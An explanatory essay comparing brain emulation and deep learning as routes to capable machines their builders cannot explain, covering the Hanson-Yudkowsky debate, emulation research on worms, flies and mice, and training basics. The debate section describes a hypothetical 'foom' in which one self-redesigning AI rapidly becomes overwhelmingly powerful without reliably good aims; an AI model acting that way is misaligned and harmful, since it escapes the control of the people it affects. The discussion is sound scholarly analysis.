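# Capability Without Understanding in Brain Emulation and Deep Learning

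## Two routes to a capable machine that its builders cannot explain

Engineers have at least two possible ways to build a machine with the abilities of a human mind without a theory of intelligence. They could scan a human brain and reproduce its parts in software, or they could train a large adjustable program by correcting it automatically over many examples until it performs well. Nobody has yet copied a human brain. Training has produced the most capable AI systems now in use, and their builders cannot fully explain how the systems work.

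Both ideas are decades old. Turing (1950) suggested that programmers write a program for a child's mind rather than an adult's, and then educate it. He expected the teacher of such a machine to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though able to predict its behaviour to some extent. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where he thought the aim was a clear mental picture of the machine's state at each moment. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compared copying a brain to moving a program to a new kind of computer without knowing how the program works.

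"Understanding" here means the builders' understanding of their machine. Philosophers have long disputed whether an emulated brain or a trained program itself understands anything, but nothing below depends on the answer, since a machine could understand every word its builders say to it even if they could not explain how it works.

Technologies have run ahead of their theory before. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) points out that steam engines came before thermodynamics and helped to prompt it, and that early aeroplanes, which owed much to trial and error, did the same for aerodynamics. The builders' ignorance may therefore not last. While it does, its consequences depend on exactly what they don't understand.

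### Three kinds of understanding

A cook can bake good bread without knowing what yeast does. She knows that she will get a good loaf if she mixes flour, water, salt and yeast, kneads the dough, leaves it somewhere warm and then bakes it. This is recipe understanding, which means knowing which procedure works without knowing why. She may also have component understanding, which means knowing how each small part responds to its inputs. For example, she may have noticed that wet flour turns sticky and elastic, and that yeast froths in warm sugared water.

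Mechanism understanding is knowledge of the internal steps that produce the result. In bread, yeast feeds on sugars in the dough and gives off carbon dioxide. Kneading turns the flour's protein into a stretchy mesh that traps the gas. The bubbles make the dough swell, and the oven's heat sets it in that shape.

A person can have any one of these without the others. The cook can bake for years from the recipe alone, and somebody else could test every ingredient in a jar without ever working out how to make a loaf. Not knowing the mechanism hardly matters until conditions change. In a cold kitchen the dough fails to rise in the usual time, and a cook who has only the recipe must guess at the cause, such as stale yeast or too much salt. A cook who knows that yeast works slowly in the cold can work out that the dough needs more time, even if she has never baked in a cold kitchen.

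A system is opaque when its builders can make and run it but cannot explain the mechanism that produces its behaviour. They may still have the recipe, the components, or both.

### Copying a brain

Whole brain emulation is software that reproduces a particular brain by modelling its parts and their connections, so that it behaves as that brain would. Hanson calls a working emulation of a human brain an "em"; older texts use "upload". *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a widely used technical account, outlines a procedure of scanning one brain's structure in detail, building a software model from the scan, and running the model on suitable hardware.

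A simulation reproduces the outward results of a system, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those results. In mathematical terms, let x(t) be the state of a system at time t, I its inputs and O its outputs. A rule f determines the next state, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and a rule g determines the output, O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system simulates the first if, given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state, it produces nearly the same outputs. It emulates the first if its rule for moving from state to state is also f, apart from a relabelling of the states.

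An animated clock face that shows the right time simulates a mechanical clock, while a model in which each gear turns the next emulates it. The emulation can leave out the atoms in the gears, just as software that emulates an old computer reproduces its processor and memory without the electronics underneath. It is much harder to determine how much a brain model could safely leave out.

On this definition, the builders mainly need to know how each type of neuron responds to signals and which neurons connect to which. They may not need to know why a given piece of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, is organised as it is. Sandberg and Bostrom treat that as a separate kind of knowledge, and they call the idea that emulation can do without it an important hypothesis. Sandberg (2013) writes in *Feasibility of whole brain emulation* that the method would copy biological intelligence "without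 necessarily understanding it". If the hypothesis holds, the builders of the first em could know an enormous amount about neurons and still be unable to say how the em does arithmetic or why it turned down a job.

### Training a network

A neural network is a mathematical function made up of many simple units, usually in layers. The name comes from a loose likeness to the brain. Each unit takes numbers from other units, multiplies each by an adjustable factor called a weight, adds the products, applies a simple fixed function to the sum and passes the result on. Deep learning is the use of networks with many layers. The largest networks have billions of weights, and two networks of identical shape can behave entirely differently because their weights differ.

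Training is the automatic search for good weights. Simon and colleagues list its ingredients: an architecture, which is the arrangement of the units; data, which are the examples; a task, in the form of a score called the loss that measures how badly the network does on those examples; and a learning rule. A typical learning rule fits on one line:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

θ stands for all the weights together and L for the loss. The gradient, ∇L, gives the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest. The rule moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction, with η setting the size of the step. Training starts from random weights and repeats this step a vast number of times, and no one decides what any particular weight is for.

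The builders of a network therefore start with complete component understanding, since they wrote the unit themselves, while the builders of an em would have to work hard for it. They also have the recipe. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, note that fewer than a hundred lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students learn to follow such code in an ordinary course. After training, what the network has learned sits in millions of weights. Lillicrap and Kording write that nobody they know can say how the network tells a cat from a dog, beyond pointing at the weights and the arithmetic. OpenAI, as a developer, describes the same division in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), writing that it designs the rules of training and the specific behaviours emerge from them. Interpretability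 research tries to work out afterwards what a trained network computes internally.

Even the recipe has little theory behind it. Practitioners found most of their methods by trial and error, as Simon and colleagues concede in a paper arguing that a proper theory is on its way. The theory they foresee would mostly describe the course of training and coarse statistics such as overall performance. It would help explain why the recipe works but would not, by itself, explain why a particular network gave a particular answer. For work at that level of detail, they look to interpretability as a partner field.

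They also write that the central obstacle is complexity and not "opacity", by which they mean being hidden from view. Nothing in a network is hidden in that way, since researchers can record every weight and every intermediate number. An em, unlike a living brain, would be just as open to inspection, because its state would also consist of numbers in a computer. Both routes thus leave the builders in the unusual position of being able to inspect everything in the machine but unable to explain it.

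### The 2008 debate

Much of the argument about what follows from this goes back to a long exchange of blog posts in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts as a book. Robin Hanson is an economist at George Mason University who had earlier spent nine years as an AI researcher, according to *Robin Hanson*, a contributor note in Reason magazine. Eliezer Yudkowsky is an AI theorist who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on making advanced AI safe and published the book.

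Hanson and Yudkowsky used "foom" to mean a very fast rise in which one AI project outgrows the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought such a rise was likely at some point. He expected it to take weeks or hours, and the resulting AI to quickly deliver advances that would take humans decades. The AI would improve by redesigning itself, with each better design making it better at the next redesign. Kaj Sotala's summary in the same volume gives their rough odds for one version of foom, in which a single hand-written AI goes without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the probability below 1 per cent and Yudkowsky above 10 per cent.

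Hanson and Yudkowsky also agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, and that it could come from emulation or from programmers writing it directly. Hanson expected emulation to succeed first, and Yudkowsky expected direct programming to. Neither man favoured training very large networks, the route that has since advanced furthest, so applying their arguments to it requires some care.

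Hanson thought the main point of dispute was whether the rise would be local, and he distinguished between architecture and content. A system's architecture is its few most general design choices, and its content is the many small pieces of knowledge and skill it holds. In a library, the cataloguing scheme would be architecture and the books would be content. If AI systems improve mainly by gathering content, and developers share much of it, the whole industry might grow very quickly without any single project getting far ahead. To do so, a project would need a series of powerful architectural insights, each of which helped it find the next. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it about a million times, and Hanson judged even that to be nowhere near enough.

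Yudkowsky located the disagreement in nearly the same place, asking how much of the problem of AI reduces to large insights and how much is unavoidable detail. Lillicrap and Kording, writing about neuroscience a decade later, give some reason to expect a lot of detail. Three rules are enough for unbeatable play at tic-tac-toe, but nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go well. Nor is there a short way to state what an ordinary adult knows about balloons, such as that they are made of rubber or foil and are often held by children or clowns. They argue that most of what a capable system needs comes from a complicated world and cannot be compressed. This supports Hanson only up to a point, because a trained network gathers all that detail automatically by following a short recipe, and a better recipe could help it gather every kind of content faster.

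### Two conclusions from one premise

Hanson drew a fairly reassuring conclusion from the builders' ignorance. Minds, he wrote, are like cities, full of parts that depend on one another, and "you just never know enough to manage a vast redesign". Improvement must therefore come in small steps. If many people find those steps, and if their findings leak or are sold, progress will be gradual and spread over many developers. That the findings will leak or be sold is a separate assumption, since a single secretive project could also advance in small steps.

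The other conclusion is Yudkowsky's worry that builders who do not know how their AI works have no grounds for predicting that it will turn out well. An understood design, by contrast, is built from a theory of how it works, so its builders can derive some of its behaviour before observing it. A structural engineer can calculate the load a bridge will bear before any lorry crosses it, whereas someone who had built a bridge by trial and error could only test it with heavier and heavier lorries. If opaque methods reach powerful AI first, its builders will lack the safeguard that such calculations provide.

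These two claims are logically independent, though people often treat them as opposing answers to a single question because one is comforting and the other is not. The claim of gradual progress is about speed and how many developers share in the progress, while the claim of a lost safeguard is about what builders can know in advance. Hanson believed in gradual progress and looked to testing, insurance and property law for safety. Yudkowsky denied that progress would stay gradual and thought the safeguard essential.

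Someone could also accept both claims. Thousands of firms might improve their systems in small steps for decades, while none could predict how its own system would act in an unfamiliar situation. Yudkowsky allowed for something close to this. In Sotala's summary, one of his possible futures has researchers with only partial insight improving an AI fairly smoothly, perhaps up to average human ability. He thought this less likely than a sudden rise but could not rule it out, and he still held that only researchers with strong insight had a plausible path to an AI with reliably good aims. Someone could also reject both claims. One project might leap ahead with a system that nobody understood, but understanding the design might not have protected anyone, for instance because the theory explained how the system reasons but not what it is trying to achieve.

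The two claims affect each other in practice. If change is slow, builders who cannot derive a system's behaviour have more time to observe it and can compare it with other developers' systems. If change is fast, the behaviour may start to matter before they have observed it for long enough, which makes the lack of a theory a more serious problem.

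## How much must be understood to copy a brain

Both conclusions depend on the assumption that people can build a capable mind without understanding how it works. For emulation, that assumption still rests on an argument Hanson published in 1994 and on computer models of a few small animals' brains.

### The porting argument

Hanson began by arguing that the brain is one of the most complex systems known, and that writing an intelligent program from scratch might be one of the hardest design tasks people ever face. Computers keep getting faster anyway, so engineers might have machines with the computing power of a brain well before they know how to program them to think like one.

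He then imagined that neuroscience advances in only one respect. Researchers learn to identify small units in the brain, such as neurons, clusters of neurons, or synapses (the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another). Each unit has limited internal states and a limited number of ways to affect its neighbours. The researchers find a "good enough" model of how each unit's state changes when its neighbours act on it, but they still don't understand the brain's larger organisation. Hanson thought such models must exist, though they might be hard to find. Ordinary physics and chemistry act locally, so a unit responds only to what reaches it, and brain states are stable against small disturbances, so small errors in a model should not matter much.

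Finally, somebody takes a brain apart, records every unit with its state and connections, and runs all the unit models together on a computer. If the models are good enough, the whole should behave much as the original did, even though nobody has written code to do arithmetic or tell jokes. Hanson compared this to porting a program, which means moving it to a new kind of computer. He wrote that a programmer can port a program without understanding it "if one understands the language it was written in".

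Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* gives his reasons for thinking that people can learn the brain's language. Steven Byrnes, a critic of the argument, quotes the passage at length in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023). Hanson argued that the brain's main function is to process signals, and that evolution has made this processing robust. The parts of a neuron that handle signals should therefore be largely isolated from the far more numerous other processes inside it. Artificial ears and eyes already exploit this isolation. Most brain signals are also spikes, brief electrical pulses that are easy to pick out. Hanson expected researchers to understand in detail how individual brain cells handle signals "within a millennium at the most". He reasoned that whoever can emulate every cell can then emulate the whole brain, because the brain's signal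 processing is the sum of what its cells do.

Artificial ears are weaker evidence than they seem, because a cochlear implant sends the auditory nerve a crude signal that the patient's living brain gradually learns to interpret. An emulation has no living tissue to compensate for its faults, so it could adapt to them only if its models of learning were sound. Hanson himself expected that most brain models that were not quite good enough, for instance because they got the hormonal regulation of emotion wrong, would go mad or attempt suicide.

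### An emulator for the brain

Emulators for old games consoles illustrate Hanson's condition. A programmer who writes one needs to know how the console's processor responds to each instruction, and how its memory, graphics and sound chips behave. She can then copy the contents of a game cartridge into a file and run it in the emulator on a modern computer. She does not need to know how the game decides where the enemies go, and a good emulator will even run games she has never seen.

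Copying a brain requires the same three inputs. A scan of the brain corresponds to the cartridge file, models of the components correspond to her knowledge of the chips, and the hardware is a much larger computer. In the earlier notation, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), the scan supplies the wiring and the starting state x(0), the component models supply the rule f, and the hardware applies f repeatedly.

The 2008 roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom sets much the same requirement. The builders need a database of all the necessary low-level information about the brain, and the local update rules that change its state from one moment to the next, but they do not need to understand the whole. The roadmap is not an independent check on Hanson, because it grew out of a workshop at Oxford and Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes research on emulation, lists him among the participants who contributed to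 it.

The word "necessary" is a problem because somebody has to know which low-level information an emulation can do without. Seventeen years after the roadmap, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) still treats this as an open question that only experiments can settle. Its list of things that might matter besides neurons and synapses includes hormones, the brain's non-neuronal cells, direct electrical junctions between neurons, and the drift of signalling molecules through the tissue. Some experts suspect that a faithful copy would have to reproduce individual molecules and their shapes.

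Emulating a game console is easier than emulating a brain. The console's chips respond to a fixed set of instructions, and the manufacturer wrote manuals for them. Some games depend on quirks that the manuals don't mention, but the emulator's programmer usually discovers these when the picture breaks up, and she can fix the emulator because she knows what the game should look like. Neurons have no manual, and for most patches of brain nobody knows what the activity should look like.

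Hardware is the least troublesome of the three inputs. In 1994 Hanson assumed, for illustration, that a brain model would need 10¹⁵ instructions a second and 10¹⁵ bits of memory. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a web summary of the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, gives about 10¹⁹ operations a second and 1 to 3 petabytes for a human brain, roughly ten thousand times the speed and 8 to 24 times the memory that Hanson assumed. Max Schons, who led the project, estimates in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that about 20,000 graphics processors could run a human-scale model made of the simplest kind of artificial neuron, though they would spend most of their time moving data. Better component models would need more computation. The simplest spiking neuron takes between 4 and 40 arithmetic operations per simulated millisecond, while one that tracks the flow of ions through the cell's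 membrane can take more than a thousand.

### The case for reverse engineering

Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain works, agrees with the emulation camp that the first step is to map the connections of a human brain. Unlike them, he thinks the builders would then have to reverse-engineer the brain, which means working out what its parts are for. He gives eight examples of problems that might defeat a team that tried to skip this.

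During suckling, a group of neurons in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, fires in synchronised bursts every few minutes. Each burst releases a pulse of the hormone oxytocin into the blood, which makes the milk flow. This behaviour is simple to describe, but researchers needed decades to reproduce it from models of the individual neurons. They didn't know how the cells synchronised without synapses or electrical junctions between them. A computational model published in 2008 succeeded. In that model, the cells release oxytocin and a second chemical from their dendrites, the branches through which a neuron normally receives signals. The researchers had unusually easy access to these neurons and knew exactly what they were trying to reproduce. A team that copied a brain without understanding it would lack that knowledge for almost every part of the brain, and would often lack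 the access too.

Another example is taste aversion, which depends on timing. An animal that tastes something new and feels sick a few hours later learns to avoid that taste, but it does not learn to if the sickness comes within minutes or after several days. Byrnes cites research that traces the effect to two molecular processes in one part of the cortex. Both start 15 to 30 minutes after the taste, and one winds down after three hours and the other after eight. A laboratory that assumed these neurons respond only to events in the last few seconds would collect data that made no sense. Few people would mind if an em lacked taste aversion, but Byrnes suspects that a similar process makes it easier to pick up an idea one was considering three hours ago, which would matter a good deal to an em employed as a scientist.

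Other slow changes happen inside cells. Neurons can store information in the nucleus by changing which genes are active. Astrocytes, which are support cells rather than neurons, change their gene activity over the day and influence the body clock. Many receptors respond to a signalling molecule by setting off a chain of reactions that can alter almost anything about the cell over almost any length of time. Byrnes holds the conventional view that most human learning happens at synapses, but he doubts that a copy could ignore everything else and still behave correctly.

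Byrnes also frames the disagreement by comparing N, the number of kinds of component that a copyist must measure (such as types of neuron and synapse), with M, the number of functional circuits that a reverse engineer must work out. Copying looks attractive if N is much smaller than M, as it would be if evolution had built many different circuits from a few standard parts. Byrnes suspects that N and M are about equal, because the parts themselves are so varied. In the thalamus, for instance, some junctions join three neurons instead of two, and one of the three sends its output through its dendrites. He estimates that M is at most in the low thousands, since humans have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which must also specify the rest of the body.

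The same genes specify the components, so this ceiling also limits N, which helps the copyist. If the two numbers are about equal, the choice between the routes depends on which kind of item takes longer to work out. Byrnes finds questions about function easier to answer, but he says most people do not seem to share his experience.

Most of Byrnes's examples show that component understanding would take far more work than Hanson's argument suggests. They do not show that the builders also need mechanism understanding, because once somebody has measured an oddity, the builders can add it to their model of that component. His stronger argument is that a team that does not know what a patch of brain does cannot tell whether its model of the patch is good enough until the whole model behaves correctly. If it doesn't, the team has little idea which omission to blame. Byrnes quotes a history of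 neuroscience, which he says he has not checked, on a circuit of about thirty neurons in the lobster's digestive system. Researchers have known the circuit's wiring for decades and have modelled it extensively, but they still cannot fully explain how its few functions arise.

Even if Byrnes's own route succeeded, the builders of the emulation would understand how a person learns without being able to read what she has learned, much like the people who build trained networks. He imagines a reverse-engineered emulation as readable code for learning, with sensibly named variables, together with "giant illegible databases of numbers" that hold one person's experiences, beliefs and desires. Byrnes would prefer an entirely unreadable emulation because he thinks it would be safer, but he does not believe that anyone can make one.

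### Checking a copy against recordings

Builders may have another way to find their mistakes. Neuroscientists can record the activity of a living brain, fit a model to part of the recording and test it on the rest. If the model predicts the wrong activity, the builders know something is missing, even if they don't know what the activity is for. Experiments that switch individual neurons on or off are a harder test because the model must predict the effect of each change. One commenter on Byrnes's post argued that his objection applies to a copy built from a theory of what the brain does, since it will omit whatever the theory omits, whereas a copy built neuron by neuron doesn't depend on such a theory.

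Recordings can therefore replace some of the understanding that Byrnes considers essential, but they are scarcest for the largest brains. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the best recordings cover about half the neurons in a worm and about 1 per cent of those in a mouse. Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can resolve single cells only in about the outer millimetre of a mouse's brain. They conclude that anyone who wants to emulate a mouse will have to infer how its neurons behave from their structure and chemistry. They hope to learn how to do this in small animals, where researchers can measure all three.

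Another commenter proposed giving up on neuron-by-neuron modelling. He had belonged to a group called "Lo-Fi Uploading" at a workshop on brain emulation, and he agreed with Byrnes that the detailed neuroscience was too complex and costly. His group would fill a laboratory with cameras and sensors, record everything a mouse sees and does, and train a neural network to control a simulated mouse body in the same way. A second network would learn to predict the first network's weights from a scan of the mouse's brain. After that, a scan and whatever recordings existed would be enough to produce a copy. He thought this strictly required no neuroscience, although some would help in choosing the network's architecture.

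This would merge the two routes, and the product would be a trained network as opaque as any other. Under Sandberg and Bostrom's definition, it would also be a simulation rather than an emulation, because nothing in the procedure makes the network reach its outputs the way the brain does. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the risk with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well, but it would probably make something up if someone asked about a childhood event the diary never mentions, because a diary contains far less information than the brain that wrote it. Recordings of brain activity contain much more information than a diary, so they would narrow this gap, but nobody knows how much recording would close it.

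Early experiments suggest that learning to predict a brain's activity from recordings would take a lot of data. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a study by Simeon and colleagues (2024), who pooled recordings from 284 worms and trained networks to predict the worms' neural activity. The predictions held up for about 20 seconds at most. From the rate at which more data reduced the error, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that predictions over 180 time steps, or about two minutes, would require some 8,400 worms. Another team trained a network on two hours of activity from a single zebrafish larva and found that adding data from two other fish did not help. Pooling worked better in mice. Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one network on activity from the visual cortex of eight mice watching films. After they retrained only the input and output parts for a new mouse, the network predicted that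 mouse's neural activity more accurately than a network trained on that mouse alone.

### Worm, fly, mouse and human

The figures below, from Zanichelli and colleagues, show how far researchers have got with collecting the data for an emulation.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Single neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Complete | About half |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, checking under way | Roughly 70 to 80 per cent |
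| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Complete | Only in parts of the brain |
| Mouse | About 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre of cortex, about 2 per cent of its neurons fully checked | Up to 1 million |
| Human | About 86 billion | 1 cubic millimetre of cortex, 104 neurons fully checked | About 100 |

Sceptics often point to the worm. Biologists published its wiring in 1986, and no model yet reproduces all of its behaviour. Byrnes includes this among his eight examples and calls the data on the worm abundant, but Zanichelli and colleagues blame the failure on a shortage of data. Researchers have measured the electrical behaviour of only a small subset of the worm's ion channels, the pores that let charged particles in and out of its cells, so OpenWorm, a volunteer project that started in 2011, had to borrow many values from other species. When Randi and colleagues (2023) stimulated neurons one at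 a time and tracked the effects across 23,433 pairs of neurons, the signals often differed from what the wiring would predict, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses. No model of the worm includes the largest family of these chemicals, the neuropeptides.

BAAIWorm, a 2024 model by Zhao and colleagues, simulates 136 of the worm's neurons and connects them to a simulated body with 96 muscles. Zhao and colleagues checked their models of single neurons against recordings from five representative cells. They set the synapse strengths with an automatic search, which adjusted them until the network's activity resembled that of real worms. The simulated worm follows a chemical trail with a realistic zigzag motion and does little else. The worm is a poor test of Hanson's claim that good component models add up to a working brain, because nobody has had good models of its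 components. It does show that people can have the wiring for forty years without understanding the 300 components.

The fruit fly provides the best evidence for the porting argument. Shiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, took the complete wiring of a fly's brain and gave more than 127,000 neurons the same very simple rule. A neuron's voltage u rises with the current I that it receives and otherwise leaks back towards its resting value:

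τ du/dt = −(u − u_rest) + R I(t)

The constants τ and R set how quickly the voltage leaks away and how strongly the current affects it. When u reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and its voltage resets. The wiring diagram determined how strongly each neuron affects the others, and predictions of each neuron's signalling chemical determined whether it excites or inhibits them. The team adjusted only the overall strength of a synapse, setting it so that strong stimulation of the sugar-sensing neurons produced about 80 per cent of the maximum response in a neuron that extends the fly's feeding tube.

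The model then reproduced much of what biologists knew about how flies feed and groom their antennae, and it correctly predicted that a little-understood type of taste neuron suppresses feeding. Experiments agreed with 91 per cent of its 164 predictions. Nobody had programmed either behaviour, and a crude rule for the components was enough, as one would expect from Hanson's argument. But the test covered only a small part of what a fly does. The team chose two circuits that were already well understood, and used one of them to set the model's only adjustable number. The model's neurons also have no spontaneous activity, so most of the simulated brain stays silent during feeding.

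A model of the fly's visual system already combines copying with training. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) took their network's connections from brain scans, then trained it to detect motion in film clips in order to find unknown properties, such as the strength of each type of synapse. The simulated neurons responded to brightness and direction much as the corresponding neurons do in real flies, although the network was not trained on recordings of those neurons. This suggests that training can supply some unmeasured facts about components, provided that the wiring is right and the trainers know what the circuit is for. Learning what a circuit is for is part of reverse engineering it, which fits Byrnes's view of how copying a brain has to proceed.

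In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected both fly models to a simulated body that walks towards food, stops to clean itself and eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* repeated the company's description of the result. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. The model uses only a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from a fly's brain to its body, and the team chose by hand how strongly each one affects the body. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, turn the commands into steps. The visual model runs but has little influence on behaviour so far. Eon Systems warns against treating the result as proof that wiring alone can produce everything a fly does. Shiu worked on both the virtual fly and the brain model, co-wrote the 2025 report and is an Eon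 shareholder, so these sources are not fully independent.

A wiring diagram published in June 2026 may help with modelling the connection between brain and body. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes how the diagram traces the interactions between the fly's central nervous system and the rest of its body. The diagram suggests that local circuits throughout the nervous system share control of behaviour. If so, a model that passes a few commands from the brain to a trained body leaves out part of what controls the fly's behaviour.

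For mice, researchers have modelled only regions of the brain. Billeh and colleagues (2020) modelled a column of visual cortex with about 52,000 detailed neurons, surrounded by 179,000 simpler ones. The Blue Brain Project built a larger model of rat cortex, with 4.2 million neurons, but had to infer the wiring from the shapes of cells and how close together they lay. Critics of that project pointed out that many different settings of the neurons and synapses can produce similar overall activity, so a good match to recordings does not show that the settings are right. This is a problem for every model of this kind, because a model with the wrong settings might match the recordings but fail in situations they did not cover.

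The largest human-scale attempt shows how far hardware has advanced beyond the available data on the brain. Schons describes how researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors in 2024. The simulation covered about five minutes of brain activity at 1/120 of normal speed. The team estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's head, but the scan could not show individual cells. They gave each neuron a fifth to a tenth of the synapses that a real one has.

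### Why a copy with fixed synapses cannot learn

Shiu's fly model has another limitation, which it shares with most models of whole brains. The strengths of its synapses never change. To see why this matters, divide the brain's state into two parts. Let v stand for the quantities that change within milliseconds, such as voltages, and let w stand for the strengths of the synapses. Each part has its own update rule:

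v(t+1) = f(I, v(t), w(t))

w(t+1) = h(v(t), w(t), c(t))

Here c stands for the chemical conditions in and around the cells, such as hormones and active genes. A model with fixed synapses keeps f but replaces h with a rule that keeps w constant. It can still react to what happens, and it can retain information briefly while activity keeps circulating among its neurons. Once the activity dies away, v returns to its resting value and no trace of the event remains. When the next drop of sugar arrives, the brain is in exactly the same state as it was before the first. A real fly gets used to a repeated stimulus, and a male fly remembers being rejected by a female. A human em with fixed synapses might hold a sensible conversation but would keep no lasting memory of it.

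Hanson's ems could not do their jobs without being able to learn. He imagined copies of one worker taking out loans to train for new trades, and noted that people learn most jobs by watching and working with colleagues. Experts still disagree about whether a model must be able to learn to count as an emulation. The minimum standard in *State of Brain Emulation 2025* requires nearly all of the neurons, accurate wiring, a variety of cell types and realistic timing, but does not mention learning. Schons, who helped write that report, argues in his own essay that any viable emulation must include the changes that activity makes to the wiring.

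Neuroscientists know much less about h than about f. The best-known candidate for part of h is spike-timing-dependent plasticity, in which a synapse changes according to the order in which its two neurons fire. If the receiving neuron fires a time Δt after the sending neuron, a simple version of the rule reads:

Δw = A exp(−Δt/τ) when Δt is positive

Δw = −B exp(Δt/τ) when Δt is negative

A and B are positive constants, and τ is a few tens of milliseconds. The synapse grows stronger if the sender fires just before the receiver and weaker if it fires just after. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, this rule fails when neurons fire in bursts or at different frequencies, and researchers have had to add more complicated versions. None of these would explain the taste aversion in Byrnes's example, where the gap between the two events is several hundred thousand times longer than τ.

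Measuring the true rule is hard because the best methods for mapping synapses destroy the brain. Researchers can see how large a synapse was when the animal died, but they can't measure it again after the animal has learned something. Recordings from living animals are far too short, with even the longest covering at most a hundredth of the animal's life. Most also track only electrical activity and miss nearly all of the chemical signals that help determine when a synapse changes. For the zebrafish larva, one of the two most promising animals for a first emulation, Zanichelli and colleagues found no substantial data on how synapses change.

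Errors in h would also be harder to notice than errors in f. A wrong rule for voltages should show up within seconds as activity that no real brain produces. With a slightly wrong rule for learning, an em might pass every test on its first day, then drift over the following months into habits or moods the original person would never have had. The builders could not easily tell this drift from the ordinary ways people change.

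### Costs and dates

The cost of mapping a brain has fallen quickly. The first worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron, while recent projects on small animals cost about $100 per neuron. In 2023 a report for the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, estimated that a complete wiring map of a mouse brain would take up to 17 years. Imaging would cost $200 to $300 million, and paying people to correct the computer's tracing errors would cost another $7 to $21 billion. Schons now thinks about five years and $100 million could be enough. He credits a technique that swells brain tissue so that ordinary microscopes can see synapses, protein labels that give each neuron its own colour, and PATHFINDER, a Google system that cuts human checking by a factor of about 80.

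His estimates for working emulations are much less certain, and he calls them optimistic. He expects an accurate model of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's, within three to eight years, given about $100 million. If that succeeds, the first convincing mouse emulation might cost about $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s, and the first human one might cost tens of billions of dollars and arrive by the late 2040s. He says the costs could easily be ten times higher, and the dates could slip by ten years for the mouse and 20 to 50 years for the human.

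The human estimate also assumes that prices keep falling. Schons estimates that at current equipment prices, the first human wiring map alone would cost about $100 billion, more than he expects the whole emulation to cost. To map a human brain for $1 billion, the price per neuron would have to drop from $100 to about one cent. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation.

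Progress in AI could shorten these times, as it already has for tracing neurons. One commenter on Byrnes's post expected that emulation would have to wait for an AI better than people at neuroscience. Schons doubts that AI will speed up the whole process as much as it has sped up tracing, because the process has dozens of interdependent steps, and many involve handling tissue, where chemical reactions limit the speed.

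Even the late 2040s may be too early for an em in Hanson's sense, which is a copy of a particular brain. Researchers will almost certainly have to combine data from many animals or people to fill the gaps in each dataset, so Schons expects the first emulations to behave like a typical member of the species, without any particular person's memories or personality. Schons gives no date for copying a particular brain.

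## How training produces abilities that nobody designed

An em would have its abilities because the original person had them, whereas training has no original to copy. A network's builders decide in advance how an automatic search will run. The network's abilities develop during that search, and the builders mostly find out what those abilities are by testing the network afterwards.

### What people choose

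A language model is a network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Its builders first choose an architecture, nearly always a transformer, in which attention layers carry information from one word of a passage to another. They then collect the data, mostly text that people have written.

The builders also choose the objective. At every position in the text, the network assigns a probability to each possible next word. If it assigned probability p to the word that actually came next, its loss at that position is −ln p, which is zero if p is 1 and about 4.6 if p is one in a hundred. Training lowers the average loss over all the text. The builders also decide how much compute, or total arithmetic, to use, which limits the size of the network and the amount of text it can process.

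Developers also choose many smaller settings, called hyperparameters, such as the step size η in the learning rule. They tune these carefully because a bad value can ruin an expensive run. After the first stage, they usually train the model further on example conversations, human ratings and problems with checkable answers. These later objectives define more closely which outputs count as good, but they still don't specify how the network should get from a question to an answer.

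### What gradient descent finds

Gradient descent is the search that the learning rule carries out. It is easiest to follow in a network with one weight, w, which multiplies the input. Suppose the only training example has the input 2 and the correct output 6, and the loss is the squared error, (2w − 6)². If w starts at 1, the output is 2 and the loss is 16. The gradient is 4(2w − 6), or −16. With a step size of 0.1, the rule raises w by 1.6, to 2.6, and the loss falls to 0.64. The next step takes w to 2.92, and further steps bring it arbitrarily close to 3. The network now multiplies its input by three, although nobody programmed it to do so.

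A large network follows the same procedure with billions of weights. A method called backpropagation starts from the loss and works backwards through the layers, using the chain rule of calculus to find the slope for every weight. This takes only a few times as much arithmetic as running the network once. Without it, finding the slopes for a billion weights would require nudging each one in turn and running the network a billion times.

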